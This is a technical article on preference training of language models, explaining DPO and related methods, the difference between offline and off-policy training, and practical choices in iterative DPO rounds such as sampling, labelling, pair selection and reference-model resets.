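# Off-policy and offline preference optimisation in language model training

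## Preference training and the terms offline, off-policy and on-policy

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, gathers pairs of answers to the same prompts, has people or another AI system pick the better answer in each pair, and then trains the model to favour the better answers. Since 2023 much of this work has used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs no new text while it runs, so the developer can collect all the answers beforehand and train on them for as long as seems useful.

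The model changes with every update, while the collected answers stay the same. After a few hundred updates, it may be learning from answers it would now rarely give. The terms "offline", "off-policy" and "batch" training have different meanings, but practitioners often use them interchangeably for this situation. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the training computes.

### How a language model assigns probability to an answer

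A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

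Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

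The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so training code adds the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1 per cent less likely, the answer becomes about twenty times less likely, and its log-probability falls by about 3. A policy can therefore become much less likely to produce a set of answers even though the probability of each token barely changes.

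Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer collects prompts with good answers and raises the log-probability of each answer token. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. OpenAI's early InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 such examples, and the open model Tülu 3 used about a million. These examples contain only good answers, whereas comparisons also include worse answers for the model to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues add that it is often easier to get people to judge two answers than to get an expert to write one.

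### Preference pairs, the reward model and the KL penalty

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by training a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$. Scores have to be connected somehow to the choices people made, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference of the two scores:

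$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the predicted probability, and the DPO derivation relies on this.

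With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

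The notation $y\sim\pi$ means that the average is over answers sampled from the policy, so each change to the policy changes the distribution of those answers. The standard way to optimise this objective is therefore reinforcement learning, with text generation inside the training loop.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without a reward model and without generating anything. The derivation begins with the observation that the KL divergence is itself an average, over the policy's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reward and penalty therefore fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, which for a single prompt reads

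$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, reweighted by reward. It would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all possible answers. Adding up the denominator over every possible answer to the prompt gives a total, $Z(x)$, and dividing by that total makes it one. This costs only an extra term $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

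$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose only two answers exist, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 73 per cent when $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99 per cent when $\beta=0.1$.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But the equation also works backwards. Write $\ell^*(y)$ for the *log-ratio* of an answer: the logarithm of its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

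$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels, and the sum that nobody can compute disappears. It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, which turns $\ell^*$ into $\ell_\theta$, and to take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. For one pair the DPO loss is

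$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model.

The original objective averages over answers from the current policy, whereas the DPO loss averages over the pairs in a dataset. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) specify that the two methods share the same minimiser for the *population* loss, which is the loss with unlimited pairs. A real dataset is finite, and a policy can reach a low loss on it while favouring bad answers that the dataset does not contain. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that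 no theorem links a given fall in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward. They also count it as an advantage that the loss does not depend on how the answers were produced, but this also means that DPO does not correct for a bad source of answers.

### One pair, worked through

In this example, $\beta=0.1$ and the policy has already trained for a while on a preference pair. The log-ratio of the chosen answer, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is $+2$, so the policy gives this answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is $-3$, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was under the reference model. If the answers are 300 tokens long, the probability of each token has changed by an average of 1 per cent or less.

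The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. Read as a reward model, the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, so the loss is $-\log 0.62=0.474$. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

How strongly the pair acts on the next update follows from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\;\nabla_\theta\big[\ell_\theta(y_c)-\ell_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

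A step against this gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $0.1\times\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.038$. The weight was 0.05 at the start, and it would be 0.062 if the policy had ordered the pair wrongly by the same margin. Pairs that the policy gets wrong therefore get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

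The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same margin and the same loss, even though the policy would have become *less* likely to write the chosen answer.

### IPO, PPO and GRPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of three other methods that recur in this literature, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error, $\big(\text{gap}-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where the gap is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$ the target gap is 5, which the pair above already has, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged. DPO would keep widening it indefinitely, though with less and less weight on the pair.

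*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method of classic RLHF. PPO samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and then makes several updates on them. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far from its value at sampling time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need the second large model that PPO trains to estimate expected reward.

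PPO and GRPO can use any numerical score, while DPO and IPO need pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this restriction DPO's main downside, but it is less limiting in practice than it sounds because developers can turn scores into pairs. For chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They skipped problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, since these provided no pair, but such groups give GRPO no learning signal either.

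### Two distinctions that people run together

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes Sutton and Barto's definition, in which on-policy methods improve the policy that makes the decisions and off-policy methods improve "a policy different from that used to generate the data". In language model training, an answer is on-policy if the model being trained sampled it with the same weights it has at the moment of the update. An answer from a person, another model, or the same model fifty updates earlier is off-policy.

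Offline and online describe the training run. In offline training the dataset is fixed, while in online training generation and learning alternate. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that training can be both off-policy and online. Game-playing agents often learn from a buffer of their recent experience, most of which older versions of the agent produced. The paper classes these agents as off-policy, but also as online because they keep playing and adding to the buffer. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, using "off-policy" to refer to where the answers come from and "offline" to refer to whether collection has stopped.

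All the combinations occur:

| | On-policy answers | Off-policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Online run** | The policy writes answers, takes one update, and writes new ones | The policy writes answers and takes many updates before writing new ones |
| **Offline run** | The starting model wrote the dataset, and the run is at its first update | Every later update, and any dataset that other models wrote |

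An answer generated during training can still be off-policy. IPO-MD, a method from Calandriello and colleagues, generates answers throughout training but samples them from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, so it is an online method with off-policy answers.

Offline preference training can be on-policy, but only briefly. In the original DPO recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both answers to every prompt, then serves as the reference model and the starting point for the policy. The policy therefore has the same weights as the model that generated the answers until the first update changes them.

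A fresh batch in an online run also becomes off-policy as the model trains on it. PPO tracks this change through the ratio between an answer's probability under the current weights and its probability when it was sampled. Immediately after sampling, every ratio equals 1. The first update moves the weights, the ratios spread out around 1, and further updates on that batch are increasingly off-policy. Schulman and colleagues tried repeated updates without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was $-0.39$, compared with 0.82 when they used a clipping range of 0.2.

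DPO also contains ratios, but they are not the same safeguard, because they compare the policy with the reference model, whichever model wrote the answers. If the answers come from somewhere else, the DPO loss does not account for the difference. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a stand-in reference model on a public dataset's chosen answers when the model behind the dataset was unavailable.

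Usage in the field is loose in two places. "Batch" is one of them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids "batch reinforcement learning" because some authors mean a fixed dataset by it and others mean repeated collection in large portions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drops the term for the same reason, and mentions an earlier attempt to rescue it by speaking of "pure" and "growing" batches. Preference training in rounds, where the developer generates and labels a large set of answers, trains on it for many updates and then generates the next set, is growing-batch learning in that vocabulary. (The few dozen or few hundred pairs that go into a single update are a minibatch, a different thing again.)

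The other is "on-policy" itself. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 and similar preference datasets from late 2024 were meant to be "on-policy" in the sense that some of the answers came from the model being trained, mixed into a larger pool from other models. By the strict definition, most of that data was off-policy from the start, and all of it was off-policy after one update.

### The refresh interval

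The refresh interval $s$, the number of weight updates between successive rounds of generating answers, puts these ways of training on a common scale. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same DPO loss throughout their experiments and changed only the interval.

| Way of training | Refresh interval $s$ | Strictly on-policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fully online | 1 | All |
| Online with reuse, as in PPO | A few | The first on each batch |
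| Semi-online | 5, 10 or 100 in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues | One in 5 to one in 100 |
| Batch training in rounds | One or more passes through a collected set, for instance 500 | One in 500 |
| Offline | Infinite | At most the first of the run |

The figure of 500 updates comes from one pass over a round of 64,000 pairs in batches of 128; two passes take 1,000. The choice of algorithm does not determine where a run belongs on the scale. GRPO permits several updates on each set of samples, but the training run in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues take this to mean, with some hesitation over the wording, that the run was fully online. DPO was designed for the bottom row but can be run at any interval.

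The interval is measured in updates, which differ in size. A high learning rate or a small $\beta$ can change the policy more in ten updates than more conservative settings do in a hundred. Lanchantin and colleagues ran $s=100$ without trouble on mathematics problems but found it too unstable on chat prompts with the settings they used there, where 32 updates made a full pass through their 1,000 prompts. Comparing intervals between two projects therefore requires the learning rate, the minibatch size and preferably a measured KL divergence.

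The bottom row also covers two quite different situations. An offline dataset generated by the starting model is on-policy at first and becomes more off-policy as training changes the policy. A dataset generated by other models may contain answers the policy would not have given at any point in the run. The refresh interval is infinite in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

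## How to run a round of batch preference training

The usual way to train in rounds is iterative DPO, which Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, alongside a different loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts and had it write four answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst of each four, and they trained again on the old and new pairs together. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2 to 53.6 per cent. The second run also had three times as many prompts, so part of the gain may come from more data.

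A month later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate reward model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They prompted Llama 2 70B to judge its own answers, ran three rounds, and found that it became both a better judge and a better assistant. Meta later trained its Llama 3 models in broadly similar rounds.

### The procedure

Let $\pi_0$ be the fine-tuned model and $\pi_t$ the policy after round $t$. Round $t$ then consists of six steps:

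1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from $\pi_{t-1}$.
3. Label the answers, by scoring each one or by comparing them.
4. Form preference pairs, and drop the prompts that yield none.
5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, usually for one or two passes. The result is $\pi_t$.
6. Make $\pi_t$ the generating model for the next round, and decide whether it also becomes the reference model.

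Before this, developers often run an ordinary offline round on a public preference dataset so that the first batch of generated answers is reasonably good.

### Fresh or repeated prompts

Reusing the same prompts saves the work of finding new ones, but yields fewer useful pairs over time. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, trained on mathematics and programming problems, where a pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. As the policy improves, it answers more of the problems correctly in every sample, while it still never answers the hardest ones correctly. Neither group yields pairs, and the problems in between, which are the most useful for training, become fewer each round.

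One set of experiments used three ways of choosing prompts for each round. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 790,000 mathematics problems split into five parts, one for each round. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose every time, from 55.0 per cent before the first of these rounds to 57.8 after the fifth. Mathstral 7B had already seen those problems in its earlier training and gained nothing from them, so it trained on the same 300,000 other prompts in every round. Its accuracy went from 66.7 per cent to 67.8, 68.6 and then 68.2, after which training stopped. For programming, where good problems are scarce, each round added a new dataset to the old prompts, and the share of APPS benchmark problems solved rose from 17.4 to 18.0 to 19.1 per cent.

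The mathematics runs differ in both model and dataset, so they are not a controlled test of fresh against repeated prompts. The explanation for the plateau is still plausible, and a developer can check it by counting how many prompts still yield a pair. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result from a much smaller experiment, in which 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts did not improve sonnet writing. This is weak evidence, because the other ways of building pairs produced little improvement either.

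It makes sense to split the prompts into non-overlapping sets, one per round, if there are enough of them. If there aren't, mixing some new prompts in with the old ones is a reasonable compromise.

### How many answers to sample

Published values of $K$ mostly lie between 4 and 16. For problems with a right answer, $K$ determines how many prompts yield a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, four samples yield such a pair in 19 per cent of cases, and sixteen samples do in 56 per cent. A larger $K$ therefore matters most for hard problems. *BEACON* (2025) replaces the fixed number with a rule that stops sampling each prompt when further samples are no longer worth the compute.

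For chat prompts, almost any two answers get different scores, so two samples are enough to form a pair. Increasing the number of samples $K$ raises the score of the best answer, with diminishing returns.

The answers also have to differ from one another. Developers control how much they differ with the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the policy's own distribution, and near 0 it produces almost the same answer $K$ times. Values of 0.8 to 1 are common. Any temperature other than 1 makes even a freshly sampled answer slightly off-policy, as does the common practice of sampling only from the 50 or so most likely tokens.

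### Who labels the answers

The other labelling methods try to reproduce human judgement, which is the slowest and most expensive to collect, and every round that uses it has to wait for it. A reward model can score hundreds of thousands of answers in a short time, which is why most published experiments use one. Its weakness is that it usually stays the same while the policy changes from round to round, so the answers it scores look less and less like its training data.

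A verifier checks an answer against something outside the model, such as a known solution or a set of program tests. The answer's style does not affect the result, but a verifier works only where such a check exists. Jiao and colleagues extended the method to problems without existing checks by creating their own. For mathematics, they treated the policy's most frequent final answer as correct. For programming, they had another language model write test inputs, ran many of the policy's programs on them, and used the most common output as the expected output.

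Only 63 per cent of these home-made tests agreed with a program known to be correct. Training on them still gave a score of 17.4 per cent on APPS, compared with 16.9 for the dataset's original tests, probably because there were about ten home-made tests per problem and only five original ones. When Jiao and colleagues cut the home-made tests down to the original number, the score fell to 14.8, below the 15.4 from before preference training. This suggests that a noisy verifier can be good enough if it runs enough tests on each answer.

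Some projects can build an automatic score for their own task. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe what a given internal feature of a language model responds to. To score a description, they had another model write texts that fit it and measured how strongly the feature reacted to those texts. One round of DPO with this score improved the descriptions, and a second round improved them further.

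### The policy as its own reward model

The remaining option is to score answers with the trained policy itself, which requires no separate reward model. The DPO derivation expresses the reward through the policy, so the policy can score an answer by its *implicit reward*, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, using only two log-probabilities. This score may not be reliable on new answers.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same pairs, then compared how often each ranked new pairs correctly. The two did equally well on pairs from the same dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90 per cent. Across five such distribution shifts, the accuracy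 of the DPO policy's implicit reward fell by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

That sounds modest, but it had a visible effect on training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B with each labeller and measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4:

| Labeller | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
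| Implicit reward | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two rounds of training raised the score by 3.8 points with the explicit reward model and by 1.0 with the implicit reward. The comparison used only one small model and one benchmark, though the 2.8-point gap is large compared with the gains.

The difficulty of learning to write good answers, rather than only recognise them, does not account for the gap between the implicit reward and the explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model, although the policy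 behind it could not produce a single correct route.

Razin and colleagues argue that this happens because the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum over the particular tokens in the answer. Training that makes one phrasing more likely can make another phrasing of the same thought less likely, because the two compete for probability. In one test, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed with it, and both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit model still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, far worse than guessing.

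However, Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward as good as the explicit one or better when the subject changed altogether, for instance from chat to mathematics or code. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found that the explicit model also did better when the prompts changed from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. But a new round mostly brings new phrasings of answers to familiar kinds of prompt, and in that case both sets of results favour a separate reward model.

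### Forming the pairs

If the verifier only returns right or wrong, the simplest method is to pair correct and incorrect answers at random, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for mathematics. If the incorrect answers also have scores, the choice among them matters. In *TPO* (2024), DPO on mathematics problems worked best when the rejected answers had moderate scores. Incorrect answers with high scores were too close to the correct ones for the policy to learn the difference.

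With a reward model, the common rule is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This gives the clearest contrast, and it works well when $K$, the number of samples per prompt, is small. But in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that when they raised $K$ from 5 to 200, the trained models mostly failed to improve or got worse. To find out why, they sampled 200 answers per prompt and marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They then trained four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave them 84 policies to compare.

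The best results generally came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing two good answers, two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6 per cent. The worst of 200 answers is probably too easy to reject. Pairs containing it produced the lowest training loss but a weaker model, which looks like overfitting.

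One practical recipe takes the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five is meant to approximate the point two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below. Results with this recipe did improve as the number of samples grew, reaching 49.1 per cent with 400 samples per prompt. However, an earlier published result was 48.2 per cent with only five samples and plain best-versus-worst pairing. For most purposes, five samples and the plain rule seem the better choice, since the recipe needed 80 times as many samples for a small gain.

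The level of the scores matters as well as the gap between them. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps and found that models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 did better than models trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, by 9.35 points averaged over several benchmarks. He and colleagues applied a similar idea to the rejected answer, choosing the highest-scoring candidate that still fell short of the best by a set margin.

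### Spending an annotation budget

When people do the labelling, ranking all $K$ answers costs too much, so the developer must choose pairs before knowing their labels. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) chose pairs using the policy's implicit reward. They sampled eight answers per prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and computed the difference in implicit reward for each pair. Labelling the pair with the smallest difference worked better than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest difference worked worst.

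This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pairs with small margins teach little, because the two margins measure different things. Xiao and colleagues used the margin between the labeller's scores, which is small when the answers are about equally good. The margin in implicit reward is small when the policy has not yet learned to tell the answers apart. The ideal pair has a small margin in implicit reward and a large one in the labeller's scores. Pairs with a small implicit reward margin leave the policy plenty to learn, since its ranking of them matched the labeller's only about 55 per cent of the time.

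Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds on Llama 3 8B with 30,000 prompts in all, and varied how many they used in each round. A reward model played the part of the human labeller, and both it and GPT-4 judged the final models against GPT-4's answers:

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, labeller as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
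| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

They recommend using more of the budget in the early rounds, because a better early policy generates better answers for the later ones. The evidence for this is weak. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 13 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the two judges disagree about whether a decreasing or an even budget is better. Both ranked the increasing budget last. An even split is therefore a safe default, and there is no evidence for saving most of the budget for the end.

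Jiao and colleagues provide some support for using higher-quality labels first. They had two labellers for mathematics, GPT-4o and the weaker majority vote of the policy's own answers. Using GPT-4o's labels in the first round and the majority vote's in the second gave 67.8 per cent on MATH. The reverse order, with the same prompts for each labeller, gave 65.2 per cent.

### Updates in one round

Suppose a round trains once on 20,000 pairs, in minibatches of 256. If each prompt gets eight answers and yields one pair, the policy first has to generate 160,000 answers. Training then takes $20{,}000/256\approx 78$ updates. The pairs in the last update come from a policy 77 updates old, and the average pair is about 38 updates old when training uses it. A second pass doubles the updates to 156 and the average age to about 78.

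Only the first 256 pairs, 1.3 per cent of the round, are strictly on-policy. Whether this does any harm depends on how far 78 updates move the policy, which tests of the refresh interval are meant to measure. The number of updates per round varies widely in published work. Yang and colleagues, comparing selection methods, trained on 5,000 pairs per round in batches of 128, which makes 39 updates. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, used 12,000 pairs in batches of 8, which makes 1,500 updates, so the pairs were on average 750 updates old when they were used. Both used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, so "three rounds" meant very different amounts of training in the two projects.

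The developer must also choose which weights to start each round from. Most continue from $\pi_{t-1}$, the model that wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues instead restarted from the fine-tuned model each round and trained it on all the pairs collected so far. Restarting keeps the total number of updates down and stops the side effects of earlier rounds from accumulating in the weights. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a personality trait planted in the starting model did not grow stronger over repeated DPO cycles when each cycle restarted from the initial model. However, the answers then come from a different model than the one being trained, so the data is off-policy from the first update.

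### Keeping or resetting the reference model

After the round, the developer can keep $\pi_0$ as the reference model or reset the reference to $\pi_t$. Yang and colleagues kept it, while Jiao and colleagues and He and colleagues reset it. The formula for the optimal policy shows what the choice does. Suppose that training solves every round exactly and that the labels follow the same reward $r$ each time. With resets, round $t$ then ends at

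$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". Putting the formula for $\pi_{t-1}$ into the one for $\pi_t$, and so on back to the start, multiplies $T$ such exponentials together:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\right)$$

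This is the solution of a single round with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/T$. Training for three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore has the same solution as training for one round at about $\beta=0.033$. In the earlier example with two answers, one round at $\beta=1$ gave the better answer a probability of 73 per cent. A second round with the reference reset raises this to 88 per cent, and a third raises it to 95 per cent. The KL divergence from the original model grows from 0.11 after the first round to 0.50 after the third.

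With a fixed reference $\pi_0$, every round has the same solution, proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. Later rounds bring better data for reaching that solution but do not change it. If the reference is instead reset to the latest policy each round, the policy can move as far again every time, until nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring answer.

A developer who wants to reset can compensate by raising $\beta$. When it differs between rounds, the inverses add up:

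$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{total}}}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{\beta_T}$$

Three rounds at 0.3 thus correspond to one round at 0.1. Jiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for six rounds, using values of 0.5 and 0.6. The six rounds together amount to about 0.09, an ordinary setting for a single round, although the individual values look cautious.

The rewards also add up across rounds. Labelling errors that differ from round to round partly cancel, but if the same reward model labels every round and is biased towards long answers, that bias is counted $T$ times.

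The same algebra shows a problem with letting the policy label its own answers through the implicit reward. An exactly trained $\pi_1$ has the implicit reward $r$ it was trained on, apart from a constant for each prompt. With a fixed reference, $\pi_1$ is already the solution for that reward, so another round changes nothing. If the reference is reset, the next round only halves the effective $\beta$. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a related scheme in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability and the reference resets every round. Solving one round exactly gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$, so at $\beta=1$ a split of 60 to 40 between two answers becomes 69 to 31. This helps on prompts where the policy's most likely answer is usually right, but makes the policy more confident in wrong answers on other prompts.

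Real rounds only approximate these formulas, which assume that when two answers are close in quality, a labeller prefers the better one only slightly more often. A reward model used as a labeller always picks the answer with the higher score. DPO then has no finite solution, so how far the policy moves depends on when training stops. $\beta/T$ is best used as a warning about the direction of drift, and measuring the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ gives the actual distance.

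Fu and Xue blame resetting for a decline they observed in win rate. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds with resets, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10 per cent of pairs. The win rate over the fine-tuned model rose from 56.8 to 61.5 per cent in the second round, then fell to 59.7 in the third. Without swapped labels it kept rising, from 58.2 to 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. To fix the decline, they used a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, including the original, as the next reference. With the noisy labels, the third-round win rate was then 68.4 per cent.

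The result is consistent with a reset passing one round's mistakes on to the next. But Fu and Xue did not run the same three rounds with $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference, so the decline could also come from 4,500 updates on noisy data. Their averaged reference also improved the third round when there was no noise, from 63.9 to 70.8, so protection from noise cannot be its only benefit. Until someone tests a fixed reference in the same setup, the case for it rests mainly on the algebra. A fixed reference is safer when the labels are doubtful or the number of rounds is open-ended. Resetting suits a few rounds with a reliable labeller, with $\beta$ raised in proportion to the number of rounds.

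## Why answers from an older or different model teach less

DPO fits pairs from an earlier policy as easily as fresh ones, and its loss falls whether or not the current policy would still write the answers in them. But people judge a model by the answers it generates, and if those no longer resemble the answers in the data, a low loss is weak evidence that they are good.

### Errors that the loss does not detect

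Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of one half each and practically never gives C, so a dataset of its answers contains only A and B. Answer A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and C is nonsense. The table compares the optimal policy for $\beta=1$ with a faulty one:

| Answer | Reference model | Optimal policy | Faulty policy |
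|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73.1% | 7.31% |
| B | 50% | 26.9% | 2.69% |
| C | About 0 | About 0 | 90% |

The faulty policy gives A and B a tenth of their optimal probabilities. This lowers both log-ratios by the same amount, so the margin between them is still 1 and the DPO loss is the same, even though nine out of ten answers are nonsense. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) contains a similar counterexample, in which the policy improves on the DPO objective and then mostly generates the worst answer. More data would not help, because the counterexample already assumes unlimited pairs from the starting model.

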